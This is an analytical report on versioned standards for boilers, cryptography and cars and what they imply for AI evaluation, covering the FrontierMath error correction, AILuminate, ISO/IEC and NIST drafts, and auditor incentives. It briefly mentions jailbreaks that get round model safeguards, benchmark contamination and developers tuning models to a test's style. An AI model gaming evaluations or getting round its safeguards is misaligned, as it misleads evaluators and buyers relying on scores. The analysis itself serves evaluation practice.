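In November 2025, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* still directed readers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, which ISO had withdrawn. If NIST adopts the 2025 edition under the same FIPS number, two "FIPS 140-3" certificates could be based on different requirements, and readers would need the validation dates to tell them apart.

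### Scheduled editions and numbered exceptions for boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote its first boiler code in 1914, after decades of fatal explosions. It now issues a new edition of its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code on 1 July of every odd-numbered year. Changes generally become mandatory six months later, except for equipment already under contract. A manufacturer therefore knows well in advance when the main text can change, and can't have it rewritten just before one of its vessels is inspected.

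ASME's committees also approve numbered "code cases" so that people with a new alloy or a better way to inspect a weld don't have to wait two years for the next edition of the Code. Each case allows an alternative to the Code's rules or covers something the Code doesn't yet address. Code Case 2235, for example, let manufacturers examine certain welds with ultrasound instead of radiography. When the committee revises a case, it adds a suffix, as in 2235-9. Manufacturers don't have to use a case, but if they do, they must name it on the vessel's data report, along with the edition of the Code. An inspector who doesn't work for the manufacturer signs the report.

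ASME's numbered cases prevent unrecorded exceptions. When Anthropic replaced the autonomy tests that its policy specified in 2024, it had to decide for itself whether the change needed a formal amendment. Under ASME's system, a committee would have approved the replacement as a numbered case, and every later result would have cited it. The drawback is that two vessels built to the same edition may have met different rules, so anyone comparing them also has to look up the cases.

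### End dates for encryption certificates

US federal agencies that need to encrypt data must use validated cryptographic modules. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that accredited independent laboratories test each module, and the programme, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, then reviews the results. A certificate normally stays active for five years.

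The US government approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 to replace FIPS 140-2, which dated from 2001. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, laboratories could submit modules under the new standard from 22 September 2020 and under the old one for another year, with extensions until the following spring. Old certificates could stay active until 21 September 2026, when they became "historical" (Ivezic 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies could therefore buy modules certified under either standard for six years, but every certificate stated which standard applied.

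NIST tells agencies not to put modules with historical status into new systems but lets them buy more for existing systems, whereas a revoked certificate is no longer valid. Old records stay online, so NIST's *Certificate #29*, for a device validated under FIPS 140-1, still lists the device's algorithms and the reason for its historical status. A current record is much like the complete claim described earlier. For example, the record for a module used by the Go programming language lists the standard, the security level, the approved algorithms, the condition that the module runs in its approved mode, and an end date of 12 November 2031.

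The end date keeps an old pass from counting as current indefinitely. It also makes up for the missing fifth check, because a manufacturer that wants to keep selling its module for new systems has to submit it for testing against the new version of the standard.

A deadline only works if laboratories and reviewers can finish their work in time. In July 2026, two months before the cut-off, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules in review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It told cloud providers waiting for a certificate that they could keep the old module or switch early to the uncertified new one, but that they had to record either choice as an open vulnerability.

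Certification rules for voting machines require a cryptographic module with an active certificate, but some manufacturers had chosen modules whose certificates were active when development began and would expire before testing ended. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) allows exceptions case by case. The manufacturer has to justify its choice in writing, an independent laboratory makes a recommendation, and the commission decides in coordination with NIST. Systems submitted from 1 January 2027 get no exception. Under OpenAI's framework, requirements can also be relaxed when circumstances change, but the company that benefits makes the decision, and the adjustment has no end date.

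### Dated ratings for cars

Euro NCAP, a body backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has published crash-test ratings since 1997. It gives cars up to five stars and makes the tests harder every few years. It labels each rating with the year of the test and warns buyers against comparing stars from different years.

In 2005 Euro NCAP gave the new Fiat Punto, then called the Grande Punto, five stars for protecting adults. Fiat updated the car but kept selling the same basic design. When Euro NCAP rated it again in December 2017, it became the first car to receive no stars.

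The Punto's five stars in 2005 and zero stars in 2017 were both correct under the rules of the time. In 2005 Euro NCAP published separate star ratings, and the Punto received five stars for protecting adults in the car, three for children and three for pedestrians. From 2009 each car got a single overall rating, which depended on a minimum score in each of four areas. In 2017 the Punto scored 51 percent for adults, 43 percent for children, 52 percent for pedestrians and 0 percent for safety-assistance technology, such as automatic emergency braking. The 0 percent score alone ruled out even one star.

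The Punto is close to the anchor used earlier to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the system, because the criteria changed far more than the car did. Nearly all of the five-star drop comes from the new criteria, and much of that from criteria for equipment that few cars had in 2005. A buyer would be wrong to think the car had become five stars more dangerous. It would also be a mistake to choose the Punto for its five stars from 2005 over a new car with three, because the new car had passed much harder tests.

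People who read the dates won't mistake a change in the scale for a change in the car. But they can't tell from the dates how a 2005 car would do in the 2017 tests. Euro NCAP had to assess the Punto again to find that out, and it doesn't reassess most old models.

### What a version number can't fix

All three devices control changes to the text but do much less to control how people apply it. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a public log of changes to the programme's guidance, contains an example. In April 2026 NIST deleted two sentences about random-number generation because its reviewers had not been applying them. Taken literally, the sentences would have kept part of CPU Jitter, a method that extracts randomness from tiny variations in a processor's timing, out of a favoured category of "vetted" techniques, but reviewers had let it in anyway. The same update added a requirement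 that reviewers had always enforced without a written rule. Before the update, a manufacturer who relied on the published text might have missed that requirement and would have followed a restriction that reviewers did not apply.

The programme has since tried to make its reviewers more consistent. According to atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025), a testing laboratory's report on an industry conference, the programme introduced a review checklist and stopped accepting precedent as an excuse for not meeting updated expectations. These changes should make modules reviewed in the same month easier to compare, but may make modules reviewed years apart harder to compare, since a design that passed in 2023 could fail in 2026 under the same FIPS number.

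Manufacturers also design to the test, and a stable, public test makes this easier. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing the driver-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating. The driver-side scores were still accurate and the criteria hadn't changed, but the scores had become a worse guide to the safety of the whole car. (Volkswagen went further and programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test.) Harder protocols, such as the passenger-side rating the institute then introduced, fix the problem until manufacturers adapt again.

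Companies can influence the committees too. In 1971 the vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee on heating boilers was an executive at a firm that dominated the market for switches that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A smaller competitor, Hydrolevel, had begun selling a version with a time delay. The executive helped write a letter asking ASME about such delays, and helped draft the reply, which suggested that they were dangerous. His company's salespeople then used the reply against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law. All this happened through an interpretation of the Code, without any change to its text. That is a good reason for ISO/IEC's rule that clarifications can't alter requirements, though somebody still has to decide whether a particular clarification does.

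Finally, anyone can buy most "public" standards, but they are not always free to read. FIPS 140-2 contained its own requirements, and NIST gave it away. FIPS 140-3 refers to ISO texts, and NIST says each individual must own a copy. The new edition of ISO/IEC 19790 costs €78.65 (ISO/IEC, 2025), so a team of ten would pay €786.50, plus the cost of the companion standard on testing. NIST has offered a limited number of free copies, but the revision still made the criteria harder for outsiders to check.

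In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused in order to protect the owners' copyright. These were harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a product that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law. The court held that such standards are part of EU law and that people's interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for refusal. It did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright protection, and the ruling doesn't apply to standards with no such role in EU law.

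### Would this work for AI?

Boilers and cars are easier to standardise than AI models. Engineers have known for a century how boilers burst, and steel behaves the same way from one edition of the Code to the next. People who test AI models still disagree about what to measure, as Anthropic's repeated redefinition of automated research shows. With a version number, readers can see which definition a verdict was based on, but the number can't settle the disagreement.

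The other objection is that an AI standard revised as slowly as FIPS 140-2 would be useless for most of its life. FIPS 140-2 lasted 18 years, even though its successor's text calls for a review at least every five. NIST did review it after five years, but could not get agreement on a replacement until ISO published the 2012 edition of its own standard.

But some standards change quickly. FIPS 140-3 is in a sense one of them, because NIST can revise its lower layers without changing the top-level text, which has stayed the same since 2019. The middle layer consists of NIST publications that replace particular annexes of the ISO standard, including the list of approved algorithms, and NIST can revise these without ISO's agreement. The lowest layer is guidance, which NIST updated in February, April, August and November 2026. Each entry in the guidance's change log is dated, is listed as new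 or revised guidance, and usually describes what changed.

NIST also schedules some changes in advance. In April 2026 it strongly recommended that laboratories evaluate physical sources of randomness under several operating conditions, and announced that it would require this after 31 December. When NIST retires an algorithm, it sets a date after which it rejects new modules that use the algorithm and, where necessary, another date on which existing certificates become historical. An AI evaluator could retire a faulty test in the same way, first refusing it in new assessments and later marking the old results as out of date.

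ISO/IEC also have quicker routes. A committee can issue a "publicly available specification" if a simple majority approves it in an eight-week ballot, but the document expires within six years unless the committee converts it into something more permanent. ISO/IEC can also assign a maintenance agency to update a text that needs frequent changes, such as the list of country codes.

Software standards can change even faster. The editors of HTML, the language of web pages, often change it several times a week, and they keep a permanent snapshot of every change so people can refer to an exact text. The Unicode Consortium, which assigns a number to every character that computers display, usually releases a new version once a year. It never removes or renumbers a character, so old documents stay readable. These standards don't need an outside body to certify each product, which is the slow step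 in cryptography.

In August 2024 NIST approved its first three standards for encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, and it added the corresponding self-tests to the FIPS 140-3 guidance the same day. Certification took much longer to catch up. OpenSSL, a software library that much of the internet relies on, shipped two of the new algorithms in April 2025. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that its certificate arrived about 19 months later, in November 2026. By December, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records he examined covered either algorithm.

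OpenAI released o3 in the same month that OpenSSL shipped those algorithms. After a 19-month wait, o3 would have received its certificate in November 2026, when OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. These certificates also cover a narrow configuration. OpenSSL's applies to version 3.5.9 of one component, and Hurst notes that adding a tested operating environment requires a separate submission. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would rarely have a certificate for the version in use.

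NIST has tried to shorten the queue with interim validations, which last two years instead of five. It is also working on automation. In 2026, *New Publication*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), announced a draft guide on submitting test evidence in a structured format, which software could check before a human reviewer sees it. Automation should help AI evaluators more, because many of their tests already run without people. It would help less with claims like "the risk of catastrophe is very low", where reviewers have to judge an argument.

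An AI evaluator could run last year's model against this year's edition of a standard and publish the result alongside the original one. Euro NCAP can't cheaply do the same for cars each time it changes a protocol, because a crash test destroys the car. Retesting AI models would require developers to keep old models and let outsiders run them after release, which a standard could make a condition of certification.

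None of this helps with a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Euro NCAP gave no credit for automatic emergency braking in 2005, and when it later did, engineers already knew which collisions the technology was meant to prevent. An AI standard, however, may have to add tests for kinds of misbehaviour that evaluators discover only after millions of people are using a model. An earlier pass would then show only that the model had met the edition in force at the time.

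## Do public, versioned AI benchmarks and standards hold their meaning?

A version number identifies the test that a system took, but the test may contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, and Epoch AI had numbered the benchmark's versions and publicly logged changes.

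### The FrontierMath correction

Version 1 of FrontierMath had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 at research level in Tier 4. A model can run code while it works on a problem, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, so if the benchmark's stored answer is wrong, a correct solution scores zero.

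In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the group announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 came out a month later, on 12 June. The changes, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), were:

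| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The share of faulty problems is therefore

(135 + 12) / 350 = 147 / 350 = 42%

That is more than the one-third of problems flagged in May, so the later work added more problems to the list than it removed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy article, reports that earlier human reviews had suggested only about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. A typical problem takes an expert several hours and the hardest take days, so the early reviewers probably checked the authors' reasoning more often than they solved the problems from scratch.

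Using AI to check an AI benchmark risks missing errors that AI models share. If the AI reviewer mostly flagged problems where its answer differed from the stored one, it would have missed stored answers that were wrong in the same way as its own. The human reviewers could reject bad flags, but they would not necessarily catch errors that nobody had flagged.

### Higher scores, similar rankings

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked much as before on version 2, but all scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4.

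The errors had limited the old scores. If no model got credit for a faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would have scored 172 out of 300, or 57 percent, on Tiers 1 to 3 of version 1. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 50 percent on those tiers. The model may therefore have been solving nearly nine in ten of the sound problems (50 / 57 ≈ 0.87), although readers would naturally have taken its score to mean that half the problems were still too hard for it. The assumption is a little too strict, since a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem means, but faulty problems probably still accounted for most of the 50 percent it missed.

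The rankings stayed the same because the errors affected every model in roughly the same way. If two models could solve 87 and 70 percent of the valid problems, they would have scored about 50 and 40 percent on version 1. Their order would be correct, but the gap between them would shrink from 17 points to 10.

On Tier 4, the correction may not explain the whole rise. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5, at the same reasoning setting, scored about 35 percent on version 1 and 72.5 percent on version 2. The first score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. At least 29 of those 48 were sound, so GPT-5.5 had solved at most 59 percent of the sound ones. If it did equally well on the corrected problems, it should have scored no more than about 59 percent on version 2. The corrected problems may have been easier than the rest, the test settings may have changed, or GPT-5.5 may have scored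 higher by chance (the standard error on the new score is about 7 points). The two scores also came from different sources, so the comparison is rough.

### What the log lets a reader reconstruct

Epoch AI kept the page for version 1 online, with a detailed log. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, each model had a token budget, which limited how much text it could read and write while working on a problem. Models had increasingly been running out, so Epoch AI increased the budget tenfold in November 2025. It called the updated benchmark version 1.1.0 and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models.

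In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems. One had an error only in its grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five model configurations gained credit. The other had an error in the question itself, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI gave the corrected question to every model that had scored over 10 percent on the tier, and two got it right. Weaker models kept their old scores, some of which could be too low by one problem, or about 2 points.

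The log for version 2 is much less detailed. By December, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) still had a single entry, with the date and the numbers of problems corrected and removed. Readers can use that entry to confirm the 42 percent and to avoid comparing version 1 scores with version 2 scores, but they can't tell which problems changed, whether the new answers are right, or how much each model gained from each correction. According to an announcement reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI added version 2 scores for "a selection of notable models", so some older models can be compared only on the faulty version.

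This revision still did fairly well on the five checks. Epoch AI gave a month's notice, dated the change, kept the old version and re-scored some of the old models. It made the decision itself, as Anthropic does with its safety policy, but Epoch AI has no model of its own being evaluated.

A benchmark can stay fixed and still be wrong. For a year and a half, people could compare FrontierMath scores with one another fairly safely, but errors in the benchmark made nearly all the scores too low. Epoch AI could have kept old and new results comparable by leaving the errors in, but developers and governments relying on the scores would have kept underestimating how good AI was at mathematics.

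### Public questions leak and secret ones go unchecked

Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors and no way to find those in the private set. One of the public problems was also faulty, and any mathematician could have caught the error. Its text didn't match the problem its author had intended, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. Epoch AI corrected the text in January.

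Publishing all the problems would let outsiders check them, but the questions, and perhaps worked solutions, could then contaminate future models' training data. Some tests also contain dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold, for example, datasets about biological weapons or hacking.

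The usual compromise is to publish the rules and a few examples and hide the other questions. For FrontierMath, anyone can read the prompt, the token limits, the scoring rule and the code, and see how models answered the public problems. But they have to take Epoch AI's word that the hidden problems are sound and resemble the public ones, that it marks the answers correctly, and that no developer has an unfair advantage.

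OpenAI commissioned the original 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems but can't share them without OpenAI's written permission. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about these terms. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced the disputed o3 score.

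Epoch AI withholds part of the test from OpenAI to detect an unfair advantage. In version 1, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but only 237 of the solutions. It had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the withheld problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce.

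Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, but the check is weak. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the difference on Tiers 1 to 3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the check would miss a real advantage of 10 points about three times in four.

Hidden questions can also leak through use. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer not to train on them. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, by running it through another hosting company, Fireworks. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, which made the score less precise.

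NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme is stricter. NIST (2026) describes a "neutral 3rd party" that tests submitted models on sequestered data and publishes each score with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty. The programme launched in July 2026 with results from one model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on other tasks. Participation is voluntary, and the companies with the most valuable models may be the least willing to submit them.

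The organization that maintains a test can reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden test file, so that anyone who later saw the file could confirm that nobody had altered it. A fingerprint would not have revealed the errors in FrontierMath, but publishing retired problems might help outsiders judge how careful the correction was. Epoch AI could start with the 12 problems it removed, though it would presumably need OpenAI's permission for at least the five from Tiers 1 to 3.

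Even when a benchmark problem is kept secret, published work may contain a shortcut to its solution. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. The model's answer was correct, but the problem tested something easier than its author intended.

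*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open conjectures from a public collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Because the problems were unsolved, there is no answer key that could leak or contain errors. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, solved 2 of the 68 problems (3 percent).

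Epoch AI (2026) lists every solution and, for its own attempts, includes the proof and the model's full transcript where it has published them. But the problems get used up. People and AI systems have solved 17 of the 68 since the benchmark began, and future models may learn those solutions in training. Someone also has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. The method works only where a computer can check the answer, which rules out most questions about safety, such as whether a chatbot's reply would harm a vulnerable user.

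### Rounds and releases at MLCommons

MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include AI developers and chip makers, runs two families of tests and handles changes to them differently. One of them, MLPerf, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own machines, so this is self-assessment, but MLCommons fixes the rules for each numbered round. In the main division of the training test, every company trains the same model to the same level of quality, and the score is the time it takes.

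Companies submit their code and logs along with their results, and participants review one another's submissions before MLCommons publishes them. Chip makers have a strong incentive to catch competitors breaking the rules. MLCommons replaces outdated tasks in later rounds. In 2025, for example, version 5.0 of the training test replaced GPT-3 with a much newer language model. Training times for the two models aren't comparable, but readers can see from the version number that they should check what changed.

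Peer review suits MLPerf because time is easy to measure and competitors can inspect the code. Peer review would be harder to use for a claim about catastrophic risk, where the evidence may include trade secrets or instructions for making weapons. MLPerf also doesn't measure whether a model is safe, since the model is only the workload used to test the hardware.

The consortium's AILuminate benchmark does test behaviour. Version 1.0 followed a trial version 0.5 and launched in December 2024 (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). It measures how often a system responds hazardously to prompts from malicious or vulnerable users, across twelve categories of hazard. It has more than 24,000 prompts per language. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, 12,000 are for practice and 12,000 are private and used for the official test. MLCommons has publicly released 1,200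 of the practice prompts. A group of specially tuned AI models marks the responses, and MLCommons publishes an overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

A developer can use the practice set to find and fix weaknesses, and the hidden set then tests whether the fixes work on prompts the developer hasn't seen. But the two sets come from the same source and cover the same hazards, so a developer could train its model to handle this style of prompt without making it much safer in real conversations.

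The grades are also partly relative. MLCommons explains that version 1.0 compares a system's number of bad responses with those of several reference models, chosen from the best accessible open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Suppose the reference models break the guidelines on 200 prompts and a new system does so on 150, so the system looks better than the references. If a later version uses safer reference models that fail on only 100 prompts, the same responses will look worse than the references. Euro NCAP makes its tests harder by changing the protocol, but MLCommons could make a good grade harder to get just by changing the reference models. A grade therefore means little without the version number, and it would be useful to report the number of violations as well.

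A grade also applies only to the conditions of the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models received "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under standard use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, which it labels a draft, version 0.5. A company that advertised only its AILuminate 1.0 grade would be accurately describing how its model responds to direct requests for harmful things, but would be leaving out how it responds to jailbreaks.

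### Management standards and testing standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known formal standard for AI, and an outside body can certify a company to it. It covers how an organisation manages AI, for example how it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so two certified companies could accept very different levels of risk. An auditor can check whether the organisation has set these criteria and follows its own procedures, but a certificate doesn't mean any particular model passed a safety test.

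The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) calls it the technical foundation for validating AI systems, in contrast to the governance requirements in 42001. SGS has a commercial interest in these standards because it sells certification and testing based on them. Only part 2, an overview, had been published when SGS wrote this in January. According to ISO (2025), this technical specification applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to choose suitable tests. Two testers who judged those risks differently could follow it correctly and run different tests.

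The parts most relevant to frontier models are unfinished. Part 3, on verification and validation, was a late-stage draft in 2026 (ISO (2026)). Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Work on it began in April 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 8 will cover systems that turn text prompts into text, including chatbots. Singapore proposed it, and the responsible committee took it up at a meeting there in April 2026 (Indiplomacy (2026)). Its planned scope includes quality, safety, red teaming and the interpretation of results. ISO lists a working group's draft of it.

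NIST is taking a similar route but is deliberately aiming for a general standard. It plans to write a thorough "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, then submit it to the American committee that contributes to ISO/IEC's work. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for public comment, proposes a framework of concepts instead of specific methods because "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization". At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed only the outline for this topic, but it listed a full text for the companion draft on documentation.

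NIST has two other drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* proposes voluntary practices for running benchmarks and reporting results, and was open for comment until March 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives. Customised assessments can suit a hospital or a bank much better than a general benchmark does, but their results are comparable only if the organisations choose the same tests and criteria.

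### Guidance from the government institutes

The most specific guidance on comparability is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes whose members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore. It is the network's first best-practice document and is written for third-party evaluators. It separates how a model produces answers from how those answers are graded. It recommends that evaluators always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders when comparing models, but allows them to vary the prompts to find the best each model can do.

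That allows either a developer's tuned prompt or an outsider's standard one, depending on the purpose of the test. The network also asks evaluators to keep full logs, check AI judges against human ones on a representative sample, and record the exact model, provider, settings and code. Evaluators should also number their tests, with a new major version for a significant change in design, a minor version for an adjustment and a patch for a bug fix. Epoch AI treated a tenfold increase in FrontierMath's token budget as a minor version, but under this scheme it might have been a major one.

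The network recommends that evaluators tune on one set of questions and report the score on another that they haven't looked at. This would prevent much of the inflation that comes from trying many prompts and reporting the best result. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, that would leave about 40 to 59 for the score, and the standard error for a model that gets 85 percent right would rise from 2.5 percentage points to about 5 or 6. On such a small benchmark, it would make sense to tune on fewer questions.

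The document leaves out most of what people want to know about a frontier model's safety. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, agents that carry out long tasks, how likely a model is to misbehave, or whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Which of these could fail a frontier model?

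To fail a model, an assessor needs a defined test, a threshold, and some evidence that models below the threshold are dangerous in a way that models above it aren't. In late 2026, the available benchmarks and standards mostly provide one or two of these.

| Instrument | Status | What it covers | Basis for a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | How an organisation manages AI | Yes, but for the management system |
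| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published 2025 | Choosing and carrying out tests | No common threshold for models |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Draft | Quality and safety of text-generating systems | Not yet |
| NIST's testing outline | Outline | Concepts and planning | No |
| Network guidance | Published 2026 | Running existing automated benchmarks | No |
| AILuminate | Version 1.0 | Responses to hazardous prompts | Grades that a buyer could turn into a pass mark |
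| FrontierMath | Version 2 | Mathematical ability | Scores only |

AILuminate comes closest to a standard that buyers can use, because a company choosing a customer-service chatbot could reasonably require a "Good" under version 1.0, and a supplier could fail to meet it. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can break into a hardened network or automate AI research, so a good grade provides almost no evidence about catastrophic risk. FrontierMath measures an advanced ability quite precisely now that Epoch AI has corrected it, but nobody has shown at what score mathematical skill becomes dangerous.

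Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is a pass-or-fail decision by an outside body. It is better seen as evidence about whether the company would notice a problem and act on it, though the pass-or-fail result is easy to mistake for a verdict on a model. AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments, likewise covers how assessors work rather than the model itself. The EU's harmonised standards for AI belong to a separate legal process.

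Developers still set the thresholds used for the most dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute had built its own test when it supported the "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had defined "Critical".

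## When does an outside assessor do better, and when does it fail?

The best evidence on what keeps outside assessors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the terms on which some auditors worked, then measured the effect on audit reports and pollution. Outside firms did the audits throughout, and the legal limits on pollution stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the auditors' incentives and supervision.

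### Auditors in Gujarat

The old system had strict rules on paper. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees and needed recertification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state's pollution board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports, and could fine or close a plant that broke the limits.

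Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could shop for a lenient one. An honest audit required three visits a year, with air and water samples sent to a laboratory. For a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, such an audit cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The pollution board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, but lost the case.

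The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a random half of them, the researchers chose the auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the result. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed the same:

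0.25 × 35,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.5 × 52,500 = 45,000

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that auditors had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, and that many of the false readings were just under it. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59 percent.

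Under the new terms, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading over the limit as compliant. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the pool paid them, so the improvement was not due to more honest firms signing up. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the board reserved its harshest penalties. Without penalties, accurate reports would probably have done little to reduce pollution.

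Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that the changes depended on one another, because without rechecks a plant could still have bribed an auditor it hadn't chosen, and if plants had still chosen their auditors, one known for leniency would still have won more business. It is also unclear how far the results apply to other industries, or how auditors would behave after more than two years. The pollution board helped run the study, which, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, supported clear recommendations for improving the audits. In 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random itself.

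Rechecks work best on an auditor with many clients. If each plant has a 20 percent chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies the figures for one plant has an 80 percent chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies them for 15 plants has only a 3.5 percent chance (0.8¹⁵). AI evaluators assess far fewer systems. At the same recheck rate, an evaluator that falsified its results on three models a year would escape detection about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Someone would have to recheck about 67 percent of its work to make that as risky as falsifying 15 audits in Gujarat.

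### Approval before sale and tests afterwards

Car safety rules offer a less controlled comparison. US car makers certify their own cars to federal safety standards. The regulator, NHTSA, buys ordinary cars from dealers, tests some of them, and can order a recall, but it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. In the European Union, a maker can't sell a new model until a national authority has approved it, a procedure called type approval. A designated laboratory runs or witnesses the tests, and approval in one EU country is valid in all of them.

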